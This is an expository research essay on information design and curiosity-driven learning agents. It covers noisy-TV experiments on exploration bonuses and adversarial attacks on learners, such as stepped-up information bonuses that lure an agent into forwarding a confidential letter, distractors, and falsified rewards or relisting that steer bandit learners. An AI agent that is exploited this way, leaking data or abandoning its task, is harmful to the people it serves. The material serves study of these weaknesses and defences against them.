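Someone who holds information can offer it as a reward for the receiver's waiting or work. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022), in *Attention Capture*, study a designer who wants only to hold someone's attention, as a website funded by advertising might. In one of their examples, the receiver must answer a yes-or-no question. She thinks the chance of "yes" is 1/3, and she loses 1 if she answers wrongly and 1/9 for each period she waits. If she answers now, she says "no" and expects to lose 1/3. Learning the truth is therefore worth three periods of waiting to her, so a designer can keep her that long by promising to reveal it at the end.

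She has reason to doubt this promise, because when the time comes the designer would rather keep her waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the designer can solve this by releasing the information in stages. The receiver's belief in "yes" moves to 2/9 or 7/9 after one period, to 1/9 or 8/9 after two, and to certainty after three. Each stage cuts her chance of a wrong answer by 1/9, exactly enough to make up for the wait. The designer cannot take information back, and the receiver becomes readier to leave as she learns more, so the designer has to deliver the rest on time. The scheme therefore works even if the receiver does not trust the designer's promises.

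Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a designer always wants more attention and chooses the scheme that best achieves this, the user ends up no better off than if she had answered at once. Hébert and Zhong (2022), in *Engagement Maximization*, reach the same conclusion for a user who can absorb information only at a limited rate. In their example, the user chooses between two options and gains 1 if right and loses 1 if wrong. The user's preferred source would give frequent tips that are right 73% of the time, for a gain of 0.24 after a deduction for time spent waiting. A platform can instead offer rarer tips that are right 92% of the time. The user is then better informed but waits about 3.6 times as long, which offsets nearly all the benefit and leaves a gain of only 0.02, still enough to make waiting worthwhile.

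Both papers find that making the receiver less certain can help hold her attention. In *Engagement Maximization*, the platform's best scheme can include signals that leave the user less sure than at the start, which makes the next signal more valuable. Much of the platform's power comes from rare, decisive revelations. Under certain conditions, if the user's beliefs can change only smoothly, the platform's best scheme is also best for the user, who keeps the whole benefit.

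These receivers can be distracted only until the remaining answer is no longer worth the wait. A designer may also want them to act in a particular way. In a model with two possible states and two actions, Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a designer who values both attention and the action should concentrate on one of them. The designer either holds the receiver's attention for as long as possible or persuades her once, at a fixed time, and makes it worth her while to wait until then.

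Information released over time can also steer someone into work they would have refused. In *Moving the goalposts*, Ely and Szydlowski (2020) study an agent facing a task of unknown length and a principal who knows the length. Suppose the task pays the equivalent of 6 hours' work and is equally likely to take 4 hours or 10. The expected length is 7 hours, so the agent would decline. The principal always calls the task "promising" if it is short, and does so half the time if it is long. An agent who hears "promising" thinks the task is short with probability 2/3. The expected length is now 6 hours, so starting is just worthwhile. If the task is long, the principal says so after 4 hours. The remaining work is then 6 hours, which the pay just covers, so the agent finishes.

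That agent has done 10 hours' work for pay worth 6 hours, which it would never have agreed to at the start. It has made no mistake, though, and over many such tasks it would break even. The principal gets an average of 4.5 hours of work per task, compared with 2 if it had told the agent the whole truth at the start.

Withholding feedback can also motivate an agent. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, study work that can only succeed or fail, and find that the best scheme can begin with a "silent phase" in which the agent receives no feedback. In *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* (2021), the agent can quit at any time and the principal knows what the work will eventually pay. Releasing this information over time always helps the principal if, for example, the principal is less patient than the agent.

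An agent with wrong beliefs is easier to keep waiting. According to *Getting the Agent to Wait* (2024), the principal can exploit an agent that overestimates the chance of some event by promising to tell it if the event has happened. The agent values this promise highly, but the principal expects to have to keep it less often than the agent thinks. In the same model, the principal releases information gradually to an agent less patient than itself and abruptly to a more patient one.

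### Receivers who enjoy finding out

Readers of mystery novels and people watching sport want information they have no use for. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) models this demand through changes in belief. A moment has more suspense if the person's next belief has a higher variance, and more surprise if their current belief is further from their previous one.

Someone who enjoys suspense can get more pleasure from an answer revealed in instalments than from the same answer given at once. Suppose a viewer thinks the two teams in a match are equally likely to win, so the total variance available until the result is 0.25. Suppose also that the pleasure in each minute is the square root of that minute's variance. Announcing the result at once gives √0.25, or 0.5 units of pleasure. Spreading the variance evenly over 25 minutes gives 0.01 of variance and 0.1 units of pleasure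 per minute, or 2.5 units in all. If each minute also reduces the viewer's benefit by 0.1 units, a designer can hold the viewer for all 25 minutes with a single yes-or-no question. By Koh and Sanguanmoo's results, no scheme can hold this viewer longer on average, and the viewer again ends up with no net benefit.

Splitting an answer into parts does not increase how much an information-seeking agent can expect to learn in total, but it lets an adversary demand a separate action for each part.

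### How large a bonus makes an agent accept

Suppose an agent sorts a company's mail, and a stranger shows it a sealed envelope containing one of eight equally likely words. The stranger will open the envelope if the agent first forwards a confidential letter. Forwarding the letter lowers the agent's task reward by 0.6 units, and the word is irrelevant to its work. Without an information bonus, the agent expects −0.6 from the deal and refuses. With a bonus of β per bit, learning the word adds β·log₂ 8, or 3β. The expected reward is then 3β − 0.6, so the agent accepts if β is greater than 0.2.

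More generally, if the action costs c and the agent expects to gain I bits, the choice flips at

β* = c/I

An agent with β = 0.05 would refuse the envelope, but it would accept if the stranger chose the word from a list of more than 4,096 equally likely words. Making the list longer takes the stranger almost no effort, so a small β is a weak defence unless the designer also caps the total bonus that the agent can earn. The word could even be a random string. Unlike a stream of noise, a string that the stranger wrote down beforehand is a fact that the agent can learn, provided its model of the world treats it as one.

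Distrust only partly protects the agent. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that the stranger will take the letter and leave the envelope sealed. It then expects 1.5 bits about the word, plus 1 bit from finding out whether the stranger is honest, so the threshold rises only from 0.2 to 0.24.

| Possible words | Chance that the stranger keeps the promise | Expected information | β at which the agent's choice flips |
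|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Certain | 3 bits | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1 in 2 | 2.5 bits | 0.24 |
| 8 | 1 in 10 | 0.77 bits | 0.78 |
| 4,096 | Certain | 12 bits | 0.05 |
| 4,096 | 1 in 10 | 1.67 bits | 0.36 |

A bonus also makes the judge easier to steer. Suppose reading the prosecutor's report lowers her utility by 0.1, while a right verdict raises it by 1. His preferred investigation does not improve her verdicts, so she wouldn't read the report and would acquit everyone. To get her to read it, he has to make it improve her verdicts by at least 10 per 100 defendants, which he can do by implicating only 20 innocent people. He then gets 50 convictions, and she gets 80 verdicts right. But his original report contains 0.28 bits of information about guilt, and a judge with a bonus of 0.36 or more per bit would read it for that alone. The prosecutor would then get his 60 convictions back, and the extra ten would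 all be of innocent people. In this case, curiosity makes the judge worse off than if there had been no report, because she would still get only 70 verdicts right and would also have spent the effort of reading.

### Expected free energy

In most of the agents described so far, information gain is a bonus that a designer adds to the reward. In active inference, a theory of behaviour that began in neuroscience, it is part of the objective itself. An active-inference agent has a model of how hidden states of the world produce its observations. It describes its goals as a probability distribution P̃(o) that gives high probability to the observations it wants. It then chooses the plan a with the lowest expected free energy:

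G(a) = −E[log P̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, a) ‖ Q(s | a))]

Here Q(s | a) is what the agent expects to believe about the hidden states s if it follows plan a without observing the outcome, and Q(s | o, a) is what it would believe after observing o. The first expectation is the extrinsic value, which is higher when the agent expects to see what it wants. The second is the epistemic value, or expected information gain. The minus signs mean the agent seeks both.

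Supporters see an advantage in deriving curiosity from the theory instead of adding it by hand. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute that curiosity follows from the theory. They extend the theory's usual free energy into the future in what they argue is the most natural way, and get an objective that discourages exploration. If they are right, designers choose to add the epistemic term, just as they would any other bonus.

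van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022), in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, tested such an agent in a simulated T-shaped maze. A reward lies in the left or right arm, and a cue at the foot of the T shows which. The agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it has entered. Normally the sensible plan is to look at the cue and then go to the arm it indicates. In one version, van de Laar and colleagues made both arms pay out half the time, whatever the cue showed. The cue was still informative about where the reward nominally was, but the agent could not use it. The agent still planned to visit the cue, and to stay there for its second move. An agent with a different free-energy objective, which they propose in the same paper, was indifferent to the useless cue.

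However, the agent gave up nothing by going to the useless cue. Its preference for finding the reward was exactly as strong as its aversion to missing it, so an arm that yielded the reward half the time was worth no more to it than standing at the cue. The simulation therefore shows that the agent wants useless information, but does not test whether it would give up reward to get it. The formula implies that it would. One bit is worth 0.69 in the units of G, and finding the reward was worth 2 in the standard version of the maze, so the agent should give up as much as a third of that value to see the cue.

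Implementations that use neural networks may behave quite differently. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) trained agents to move shapes in an image. The agent that minimised expected free energy chose "down" almost every time and failed, while a version that maximised reward succeeded. The epistemic term was meant to encourage exploration, but as implemented, it rewarded the agent for making two of its networks agree. This was easiest if the agent repeated one action until it could predict the result very well. They conclude that the right form of the term for such agents remains an open question.

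### Is the epistemic term a stand-in for the value of information?

One defence of the epistemic term is that it corrects a flaw in how these agents plan. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that an agent using the standard formula evaluates each plan as a fixed list of actions, as if it could not change course after seeing something new. Such an agent would undervalue looking at a map, because it does not take into account that it could then choose a better road. An ideal planner would take this into account and needs no bonus. Wei shows that the benefit of seeing the next observation is never negative, as in Good's theorem, and has an upper limit that depends on the information gain IG:

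0 ≤ benefit ≤ Rₘₐₓ·√(2·IG)/(1 − γ)

where Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward and γ the discount factor. Adding information gain to the reward makes up for some of what the planner leaves out. Wei proves that this lowers the worst-case limit on how far the agent can fall short of an ideal planner.

The proof needs strong assumptions. One is that every step the agents take yields an information gain of at least 2. Another is that the designer has made the preferences strong enough for the task benefit of new observations to outweigh the incentive to seek further information. A lower worst-case limit also does not guarantee that the agent does better in any particular environment. Wei gives a formula for the balance between task reward and information gain. If the designer multiplies the task reward by λ when setting the preferences, the agent in effect maximises the reward plus 1/λ times the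 information gain, so 1/λ plays the same role as β. Wei accepts that if λ is too low, the agent may be distracted, depending on the environment.

An adversary can choose that environment. Under the formula, the maximum benefit of an observation rises with information gain, but the minimum stays at zero. The useless cue in the maze and the word in the envelope both provide plenty of information and no benefit. Information gain is therefore a reasonable guide to usefulness only when nobody has selected what the agent will find.

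Better planning further weakens the case for the information-gain bonus. In sophisticated inference, a newer version of active inference, the agent does plan for how its beliefs will change as it acts. Wei notes that this agent would match the ideal planner if it did not also keep the bonus. It already values useful information correctly, so the bonus mainly makes it willing to give up reward for information it cannot use.

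## Experiments with noise: which curious learners get stuck

An ideal agent can calculate how much it is likely to learn from an observation, but an agent that learns with neural networks has to estimate this, usually from its own prediction errors. Noise can distort the estimate. Researchers test how badly by adding a source of noise to a maze or a video game and measuring how much the agent still explores.

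### From a formula of 1991 to a TV with a remote control

In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for its model's prediction error, but an agent rewarded this way can get stuck watching a noisy TV. That same year, he proposed instead rewarding learning progress, which is the decrease in that error.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compared both with later rewards on a 30-by-30 grid. Each cell in the left half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern on every visit. The agent starts on the border between the halves and can walk anywhere. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang measured how badly its model predicted the learnable left half.

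| What the agent is rewarded for | Final error on the learnable half (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error (1991) | 7.11 |
| RND error, computed from the pixels | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Fall in prediction error (1991) | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it walks at random) | 2.35 |
| RND error, computed from the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |

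A model that guessed one half for every pixel would have an error of 7.07. The agent rewarded for prediction error did no better, so it had learned essentially nothing about the half of the grid where learning was possible. It had stopped going there within the first few thousand steps.

The agent rewarded for the fall in its error did much better, but still learned less than one that walked at random, which works well here because nothing blocks the way. Part of the reason is that training on a random pattern moves the model slightly towards that pattern. The error on it falls and the agent gets a small reward, although the next pattern will be just as hard to predict. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain by noise, since the number of visits to a cell doesn't depend on what the cell shows.

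The last row shows Bhaskara and Wang's own method. A second network, the critic, learns how much error will remain in each cell after training, and the agent's reward is the current error minus this estimate. The critic's estimate for the noisy half came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps, long before the model had learned the other half. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71% of its time in the learnable half, against 43% for the random walker and 95% for an agent given the true noise level.

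In 2018, Burda and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which had until then been only a thought experiment. Their agent starts in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from the goal. It can move forwards, turn 15 degrees to either side or do nothing. The only task reward is 1 for reaching the goal. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the goal, but with one it usually learned to reach it every time.

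They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the TV to a random channel. They tested two agents, both rewarded for prediction error but with different features. One used inverse-dynamics features, which a network had learned by guessing the agent's actions. The other used random features, which come from a network with frozen random weights. The TV drastically slowed learning for both, although in some runs the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

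Burda and colleagues also pointed out that the trap does not require true randomness. An agent makes the same persistent errors if its model is too simple, if it learns badly or if it sees only part of its environment. For example, an encrypted video looks like noise to an agent without the key.

Few researchers now propose plain prediction error as a reward, and it mostly serves as a baseline for newer methods. But most later experiments have kept the remote control, which lets the agent switch the noise on itself. This noise is much harder for agents to resist than background noise.

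### Why noise traps some agents and not others

Inverse-dynamics features should protect an agent from background noise, since they leave out whatever reveals nothing about its actions. This protection fails when the agent has a remote control. If one action changes the picture, a changed picture reveals that the agent took that action, so training favors features that include the picture.

RND can still get stuck on noise, even though its target contains no randomness. The agent could in principle learn the right output for every picture, but it has to see the pictures first, and a screen of 200 black or white pixels can show about 10⁶⁰ of them. This is why, in Bhaskara and Wang's experiment, RND worked when it received the agent's position and failed when it received the pixels. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023) also argue in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the agent may never learn the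 target well if the noise is varied enough.

The evidence on ensemble disagreement is mixed. In the simplest case, where the models always predict from the same starting point, their disagreement about noise fades as intended, and after 100 samples it is about a hundredth of the noise variance. But if the agent keeps watching a noisy screen, each random picture is also the starting point for the next prediction. The models must then predict from inputs none of them was trained on, and they may go on disagreeing.

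In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022) found that noise trapped the ensemble in some environments but not others. In MiniGrid, a set of simple mazes, one action scrambled about half of the agent's small field of view, but this barely affected the ensemble's exploration. In the video games Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, one action replaced the screen with a random photograph, and the ensemble got stuck. In Mario, it did considerably worse when random pixels replaced the photographs. RND got stuck in all three environments. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that both methods break down when the trap contains many novel states.

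A comparison from May 2026 is more favorable to ensembles. Joseph and colleagues tested seven methods, including their own, on three MiniGrid tasks with noise that the agent could trigger. Only the two pure ensemble methods continued to solve the tasks, while RND, inverse-dynamics curiosity and the other three almost stopped solving them. Joseph and colleagues write that the two ensemble methods are immune to noise "by construction", but the Mario results contradict this as a general claim. The results probably differ partly because Joseph and colleagues' ensembles predict the compressed features of a learned world model, while Mavor-Parker and colleagues' MiniGrid and Mario tests used other features or raw images. Even in the newer study, noise somewhat reduced how much of a maze a simulated four-legged robot explored with the plain ensemble. It barely reduced exploration with Joseph and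 colleagues' own method, which also discounts uncertainty that earlier steps of the same plan would already resolve.

Episodic novelty methods reward an agent for reaching states unlike those it met earlier in the same episode. A random picture is unlike almost everything, so it always counts as new, and the agent forgets earlier pictures when the next episode begins. E3B, one such method, was among those that failed in Joseph and colleagues' MiniGrid tests.

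Noise does not always do much damage. Joseph and colleagues also tested a robot arm that had to press buttons in the right order to reach new configurations. RND kept most of its performance on this task despite the noise. A method that multiplies E3B's bonus by ensemble disagreement did better with the noise than without it, and the researchers have no explanation for this.

### Exploring with a goal in mind

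An agent can also explore without any bonus for novelty. In Single-Goal Contrastive Reinforcement Learning (SGCRL), the designer gives the agent a goal state but no reward along the way. The agent learns a representation in which states that tend to follow one another are similar, and it heads for states that are similar to the goal. At first, almost every state is similar to the goal. When the agent visits a region without finding the goal, the states there become less similar to it, so the agent tries somewhere else. Once the agent has found the goal, the states on the successful route become more similar to it, so the agent returns.

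*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) compared SGCRL with an agent that combined RND with PPO, a standard learning algorithm. Both agents had to cross a four-room maze from one corner to the opposite one. One of the two rooms on the way contained noise, an extra coordinate that took a random value at every step in that room and was zero everywhere else.

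| | SGCRL | PPO with RND |
|---|---|---|
| Success without noise | 98% | 90% |
| Fall in success with noise | About 8% | About 11% |
| States visited without noise | 90% | 82% |
| States visited with noise | 36% | 91% |

The most direct evidence that the noise distracted the RND agent is that it spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as the SGCRL agent, and continued to do so after it had found the goal. The figures for states visited are less direct evidence, though more dramatic, because each random value counts as a separate state. An agent can therefore add to its total by standing still in the noisy room, which accounts for about 275 of the 371 states. The success rates fell by similar amounts, so the noise wasted a lot of the RND agent's time but made little difference to whether it reached the goal.

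SGCRL also gets direct information about what the goal looks like, while the RND agent uses that information only through its reward. SGCRL is therefore a good choice when the designer can specify the goal in advance, but it cannot replace curiosity when the aim is to discover what the environment contains.

### Getting used to being surprised

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, keep the curiosity bonus but base it on how novel the agent's prediction error is, rather than how large. An agent that keeps being wrong in the same way should lose interest, however wrong it is.

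The agent subtracts its prediction from its observation to get a list of errors, then compares this list with those from earlier in the episode. A memory network trained on errors from many episodes tries to reproduce the list, and the agent's reward is the difference between the list and the network's output. Noise produces errors with no pattern to remember, but the network can learn to copy its input to its output, in which case noise also earns little reward.

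To test this, Le and colleagues built a maze in which the agent carries the TV and can watch white noise at any time instead of looking for a red box. Adding the memory raised RND's score by about 25%, to 0.9 out of 1. An agent with no curiosity scored 0.85, higher than either RND alone or an ensemble. Most of the improvement therefore came from undoing the harm that curiosity had done.

### Subtracting the noise

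A more direct approach is to estimate how noisy each observation is and subtract that noise from the reward. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) splits the expected prediction error into noise, bias and variance. A curious agent should look for the variance, which comes from having too little data, but it observes only the total error.

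Their aleatoric mapping agents therefore use a network with two outputs. One predicts the next observation, and the other predicts the variance v of each pixel around that prediction. For an error of size e, training minimises

e²/v + λ·log v

The first term lets the network reduce its loss on an unpredictable pixel by admitting a large variance. The second charges it for doing so, or it would declare everything unpredictable. The agent's reward is then

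rᵢ = e² − η·v

with η setting how strongly the predicted variance counts against the reward. Suppose a pixel's squared error averages 4. The loss is lowest when v = 4/λ, so if λ and η are both 1, the reward averages zero and the agent has no reason to stay.

The loss depends only on the size of the error, not its cause. If the network cannot yet predict something learnable, it can reduce its loss by predicting a high variance, as it would for noise, and the agent then stops exploring it too early. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the method may remove more than the aleatoric part of the error, and that the predicted variance may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which a curious agent seeks out.

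It nevertheless worked well in their 2022 tests. In mazes of four and six rooms, the noise hardly affected how many states the agent visited. In Mario and Space Invaders, it was the only method that kept exploring successfully when the agent could call up random photographs. Without noise, RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity both outperformed it.

The method's performance depends heavily on λ in some environments. In MiniGrid with noise, the agent found 92 new states with λ at 0.1 but only 5 with λ at 1. In Mario, raising λ from 1 to 10 increased the agent's distance without noise from 616 to 1,092 but cut its distance with noise from 715 to 451. This fits the formula, because a higher λ makes the network predict less variance, so the agent behaves more like one rewarded for plain prediction error. A designer who tuned the agent without noise would therefore choose the setting most vulnerable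 to it.

Burda and colleagues saw no noisy-TV effect in the ordinary games they tested. Mavor-Parker and colleagues later found one in videos of an inverse-dynamics agent playing Bank Heist, an Atari game in which the player drives through mazes, robbing banks and avoiding the police. Whenever the car leaves a maze and returns, the banks reappear in random places, a feature nobody had designed as a trap. The agent learned to keep driving in and out, dropping dynamite as it went, because it could not predict where the banks would be or when the dynamite would explode.

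When Mavor-Parker and colleagues added the variance prediction to the same agent, it no longer got stuck. A version that worked on raw pixels also avoided the trap. In two of its five runs it explored well, in two others it explored extremely well after discovering that the police leave drivers alone if they rob no banks, and in the fifth it stopped exploring. Most of the other methods the researchers tried also avoided the trap but did not explore especially well.

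### Making sense of the outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues reward an agent for outcomes that it cannot explain afterwards, instead of those it could not predict. Their motivating example is a gambler who bets that a die will show six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but the gambler can work out afterwards that the die showed one to five, and given that, the rules imply the loss. Someone who did not know the rules could not explain the loss even in hindsight, and could still learn from another bet.

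Jarrett and colleagues use two networks. After each step, the first looks at the state, the action and the outcome, and produces a summary z of whatever was due to chance. The second tries to reconstruct the outcome from the state, the action and z, and the agent's reward grows with the reconstruction error. If z were simply a copy of the outcome, every reconstruction would be perfect and the agent would earn no reward for exploring. To prevent this, training also minimizes a second term, which measures how much z depends on the state and the action. This should leave in z only what was due to chance. If the agent watches a noisy TV, z contains the random picture, the second network can reconstruct it, and the reward disappears.

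They added this to BYOL-Explore, a curious agent that had already beaten human players at difficult Atari games. They tested the new agent in a small grid world with several kinds of randomness, and in Atari games with "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the agent's choice and repeats its previous action. With sticky actions, the new agent explored better than the original and set a record for exploring Montezuma's Revenge. It did no worse than the original in that game when sticky actions were turned off.

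Sticky actions are a fairly mild test, though. Mavor-Parker and colleagues point out that this randomness does not depend on what the agent does, so the agent cannot trap itself by seeking it out. The Atari results show that the method copes with slight randomness everywhere, which is easier than resisting noise that the agent can trigger with a remote control.

### Measuring progress with two networks

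Schmidhuber's second idea, rewarding progress, has returned in Hou and colleagues' method, Learning Progress Monitoring. The first network predicts the next observation, and the agent updates it at regular intervals. The second, the error model, learns from a queue of recent errors how wrong the previous version of the first network tended to be in each situation. The reward is

rᵢ = (expected log error of the previous version) − (log error of the current version)

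If the agent is learning, the current version makes smaller errors than the error model predicts, so the reward is positive. If the agent is watching noise, the current version is as wrong as the previous one, so the reward varies with each random picture but averages zero.

The 1991 reward compares the errors before and after training on the same observation, so it rewards the agent for memorising noise. Hou and colleagues avoid this by measuring the current error on an observation that the network has not yet trained on. They also prove that the first term has to be an average, because using the error of a single earlier model could make the reward negative even when the agent had learned something.

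Their main theorem connects the reward to information gain (IG). For some positive constant c,

rᵢ ≥ IG/c

and the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes that the noise is independent from step to step and follows a normal distribution, and that the model's parameters affect the probability of the data only through the average squared error. It also replaces that error with its logarithm, and it averages over the agent's prior beliefs, where the actual agent relies on a network's estimate.

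The inequality sets a minimum for the reward but no maximum, so it doesn't show that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, as Hou and colleagues call it. Two sources that teach the agent the same amount could produce very different rewards, and an opponent would naturally offer the one with the higher reward.

In experiments, the method quickly stopped rewarding noise. One test used pairs of handwritten digits, where a 0 was always followed by the same image and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The method's rewards for both kinds of pair fell to zero after about 150 training steps. The aleatoric mapping agent took about 400 steps and rewarded the two kinds differently until then. EDT, an episodic novelty method, never stopped giving higher rewards for the random pairs.

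Hou and colleagues also tested seven methods on a simulated car in a valley. They gave each agent an extra control that froze the car and showed random numbers in place of its position and speed. The table shows how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored.

| Reward | Explored without noise | Explored with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% | 33% |
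| Inverse-dynamics curiosity | 91% | 13% | 86% |
| EME (episodic novelty) | 89% | 32% | 64% |
| EDT (episodic novelty) | 82% | 54% | 35% |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 77% | 67% | 12% |
| RND | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33% | 13% | 60% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least, but four other methods explored more when there was no noise. With noise, its lead over the ensemble is also small compared with the variation between its five runs. The aleatoric mapping agent did badly both with and without noise, even though Mavor-Parker and colleagues designed it for noise. This may be due to its settings, given how sensitive it was to λ in MiniGrid.

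Elsewhere, Learning Progress Monitoring did well more consistently. In a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, it visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when a random photograph appeared whenever the agent did nothing, more than any other method both times. EDT was slightly ahead in the maze without noise. In Space Invaders, noise lowered Learning Progress Monitoring's score by 3.9%, while EME had the best score without noise but scored zero with it.

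By 2026, designers had several rewards that mostly withstand noise, although RND and inverse-dynamics curiosity still fail when the agent can trigger the noise. The newer rewards have had limited testing. Bhaskara and Wang tried theirs only on the grid, and the ensembles that withstood noise in MiniGrid have done worse with full-screen images.

### What an opponent could still do

All of these experiments show noise distracting agents, not steering them. The researchers placed the noise themselves, usually as random pixels or photographs, and did not adapt it to the agent's weaknesses. Mavor-Parker and colleagues even tuned each method's settings in MiniGrid with the noise present. An opponent would choose the noise after the designer had fixed the settings, and could look for a kind that those settings handle badly.

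An opponent could also use noise to keep an agent away from something. In Mario and Space Invaders, Mavor-Parker and colleagues set η to 2, so that predicted variance counted double. For a pixel with an average squared error of 4 and a correctly predicted variance, the reward is then 4 − 8, or −4. This penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid noise rather than just ignore it. Someone could therefore discourage the agent from going through a door by putting a flickering screen beside it.

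These remedies, like a reward for information gain, do not stop an agent from learning things that are useless for its task. But under the formula for Learning Progress Monitoring, a source of useless patterns would not produce a net reward just by switching to a new pattern whenever the agent has learned the old one. Suppose a screen shows one pattern until the agent has cut its squared error from 1 to 0.01. If the agent watches once at each stage of learning, it receives a total reward of ln 100, or about 4.6. When the screen switches to a new pattern, the error returns to 1 while the error model still predicts 0.01, so the agent receives a penalty of 4.6, which cancels the earlier reward.

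The opponent can get around this by showing each new pattern on a screen that looks different. The error model has no record of the new screen, so if earlier screens were hard to predict at first, it will predict the same for this one. The switch then doesn't reduce the agent's reward, and the agent gets another 4.6 from the next pattern. The logarithm also helps the opponent. Cutting the error from 0.01 to 0.005 gives as much reward as cutting it from 1 to 0.5, so a source can keep producing reward with ever finer detail.

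Experiments on learnable distractions are much rarer than experiments on noise. The closest is another test by Bastankhah and colleagues, who added a third dimension to their maze. The agent could move freely along it, and nothing about it was random, but the start and the goal were both at zero in this dimension, so the agent had no reason to leave that level. The RND agent visited about 65% of the 1,331 states and SGCRL about 40%, so RND spent more effort on a useless but perfectly learnable part of the maze. Bastankhah and colleagues did not test an agent rewarded for learning progress, and they did not add new dimensions as the agent got used to the old ones.

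Research on open-ended learning, which aims to build agents that learn new skills indefinitely, has met the same problem without an opponent. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argue in *OMNI* that even if a designer selects only tasks on which the agent is making progress, countless learnable but uninteresting ones remain, such as small variations on tasks it has already mastered. They used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. Agents trained on those tasks did better than agents whose tasks were selected by learning progress alone, which suggests that learning progress can be a poor guide to what is worth learning. However, the language model relies on descriptions of the tasks, so an opponent who writes those descriptions could make a pointless task sound interesting.

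Giving the agent a goal instead of a curiosity reward does not remove the problem either. Bastankhah and colleagues altered SGCRL's representation so that a patch of floor in one room looked to the agent exactly like the goal. The agent visited that room far more often, and frequently detoured to the patch even in episodes where it later reached the real goal. When they made a whole room look like the opposite of the goal, the agent found another route. This is closer to steering than any of the noise experiments, because the researchers chose where the agent would go. But they did it by editing the agent's internal representation, whereas an outsider would have to find or build something that the agent already mistakes for its goal.

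## Deliberate attacks on learning agents that explore

Besides leaving a noisy screen in a learner's way, an opponent can watch what the learner does and choose each observation to push it towards a particular action. Most research on such attacks concerns learners that explore only to earn more task reward later, so how it applies to curiosity has to be worked out case by case.

### One false reward

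The simplest exploring agents play multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. In each round the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a reward that varies around that arm's unknown average. Websites use such learners to choose news articles and advertisements. Many of them follow the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which in one common version picks the arm i with the highest value of

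μ̂ᵢ + 3σ·√(ln t/Nᵢ)

where μ̂ᵢ is the arm's average reward so far, σ the spread of the rewards, t the number of the round and Nᵢ the number of times the learner has pulled the arm. The second term is an exploration bonus. Like a novelty bonus, it is largest for what the learner has seldom tried.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, study an attacker who sees each of this learner's pulls and its true reward, and can lower the reward before the learner receives it. She wants the learner to keep choosing a target arm that is not the best one, and she doesn't know any arm's true average. Whenever the learner pulls a different arm, she lowers the reward just enough to bring the average the learner has received from that arm a set margin below the target's. With two arms, Jun and colleagues prove that the learner will very probably pull the non-target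 arm at most 2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²)·ln T times in T rounds, where Δ₀ is the part of the margin that the attacker chooses. The total change she must make to the rewards also grows only logarithmically with T.

Suppose arm A always gives a reward of 0.6, the target arm B always gives 0.5, and σ is 0.1. The learner tries each arm once. In round 3 the two bonuses are equal, so it pulls A again, and the attacker reports −1.4 instead of 0.6. A's average is now −0.4, which is 0.9 below B's, and the learner switches to B. It will return to A only when A's bonus, 0.3·√(ln t/2), reaches about 0.9, which happens when ln t = 18, at roughly round 66 million. A single false reward, wrong by 2 units, is enough to keep the learner on B until then. Keeping it there for the square of that number of rounds would take a false reward wrong by about 2.7.

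In simulations by Jun and colleagues, a UCB learner under attack pulled the inferior target arm in all but two of 10 million rounds, compared with only 156 rounds without the attack.

The attack corrupts only the estimated reward μ̂, not the bonus, and the bonus protects the learner. Without it, the learner in the example would abandon A for good after a second reward below 0.4, so the attacker would have to change that reward by little more than 0.2. UCB can be attacked with small total changes to the rewards because it explores so efficiently. It seldom rechecks an arm that looks bad, and the attacker has to alter a reward only when it does. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than algorithms that sometimes act at random. But randomness is not much of a defence either. Jun and colleagues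 also attacked a learner that occasionally picks a random arm, and it chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

An attack on the bonus would report every reward truthfully but falsify the count N. For example, a shop's recommendation system might treat each listing as an arm, and a seller might relist a mediocre product under a new name. After 1,000 rounds spent almost entirely on A, the learner values A at about 0.62. A new listing that pays 0.5 starts with a large bonus, and the learner will choose it about 40 times before the bonus shrinks enough for the learner to prefer A again. The seller then relists the product. This attack is much closer to exploiting curiosity, but Jun and colleagues' theorems do not cover it.

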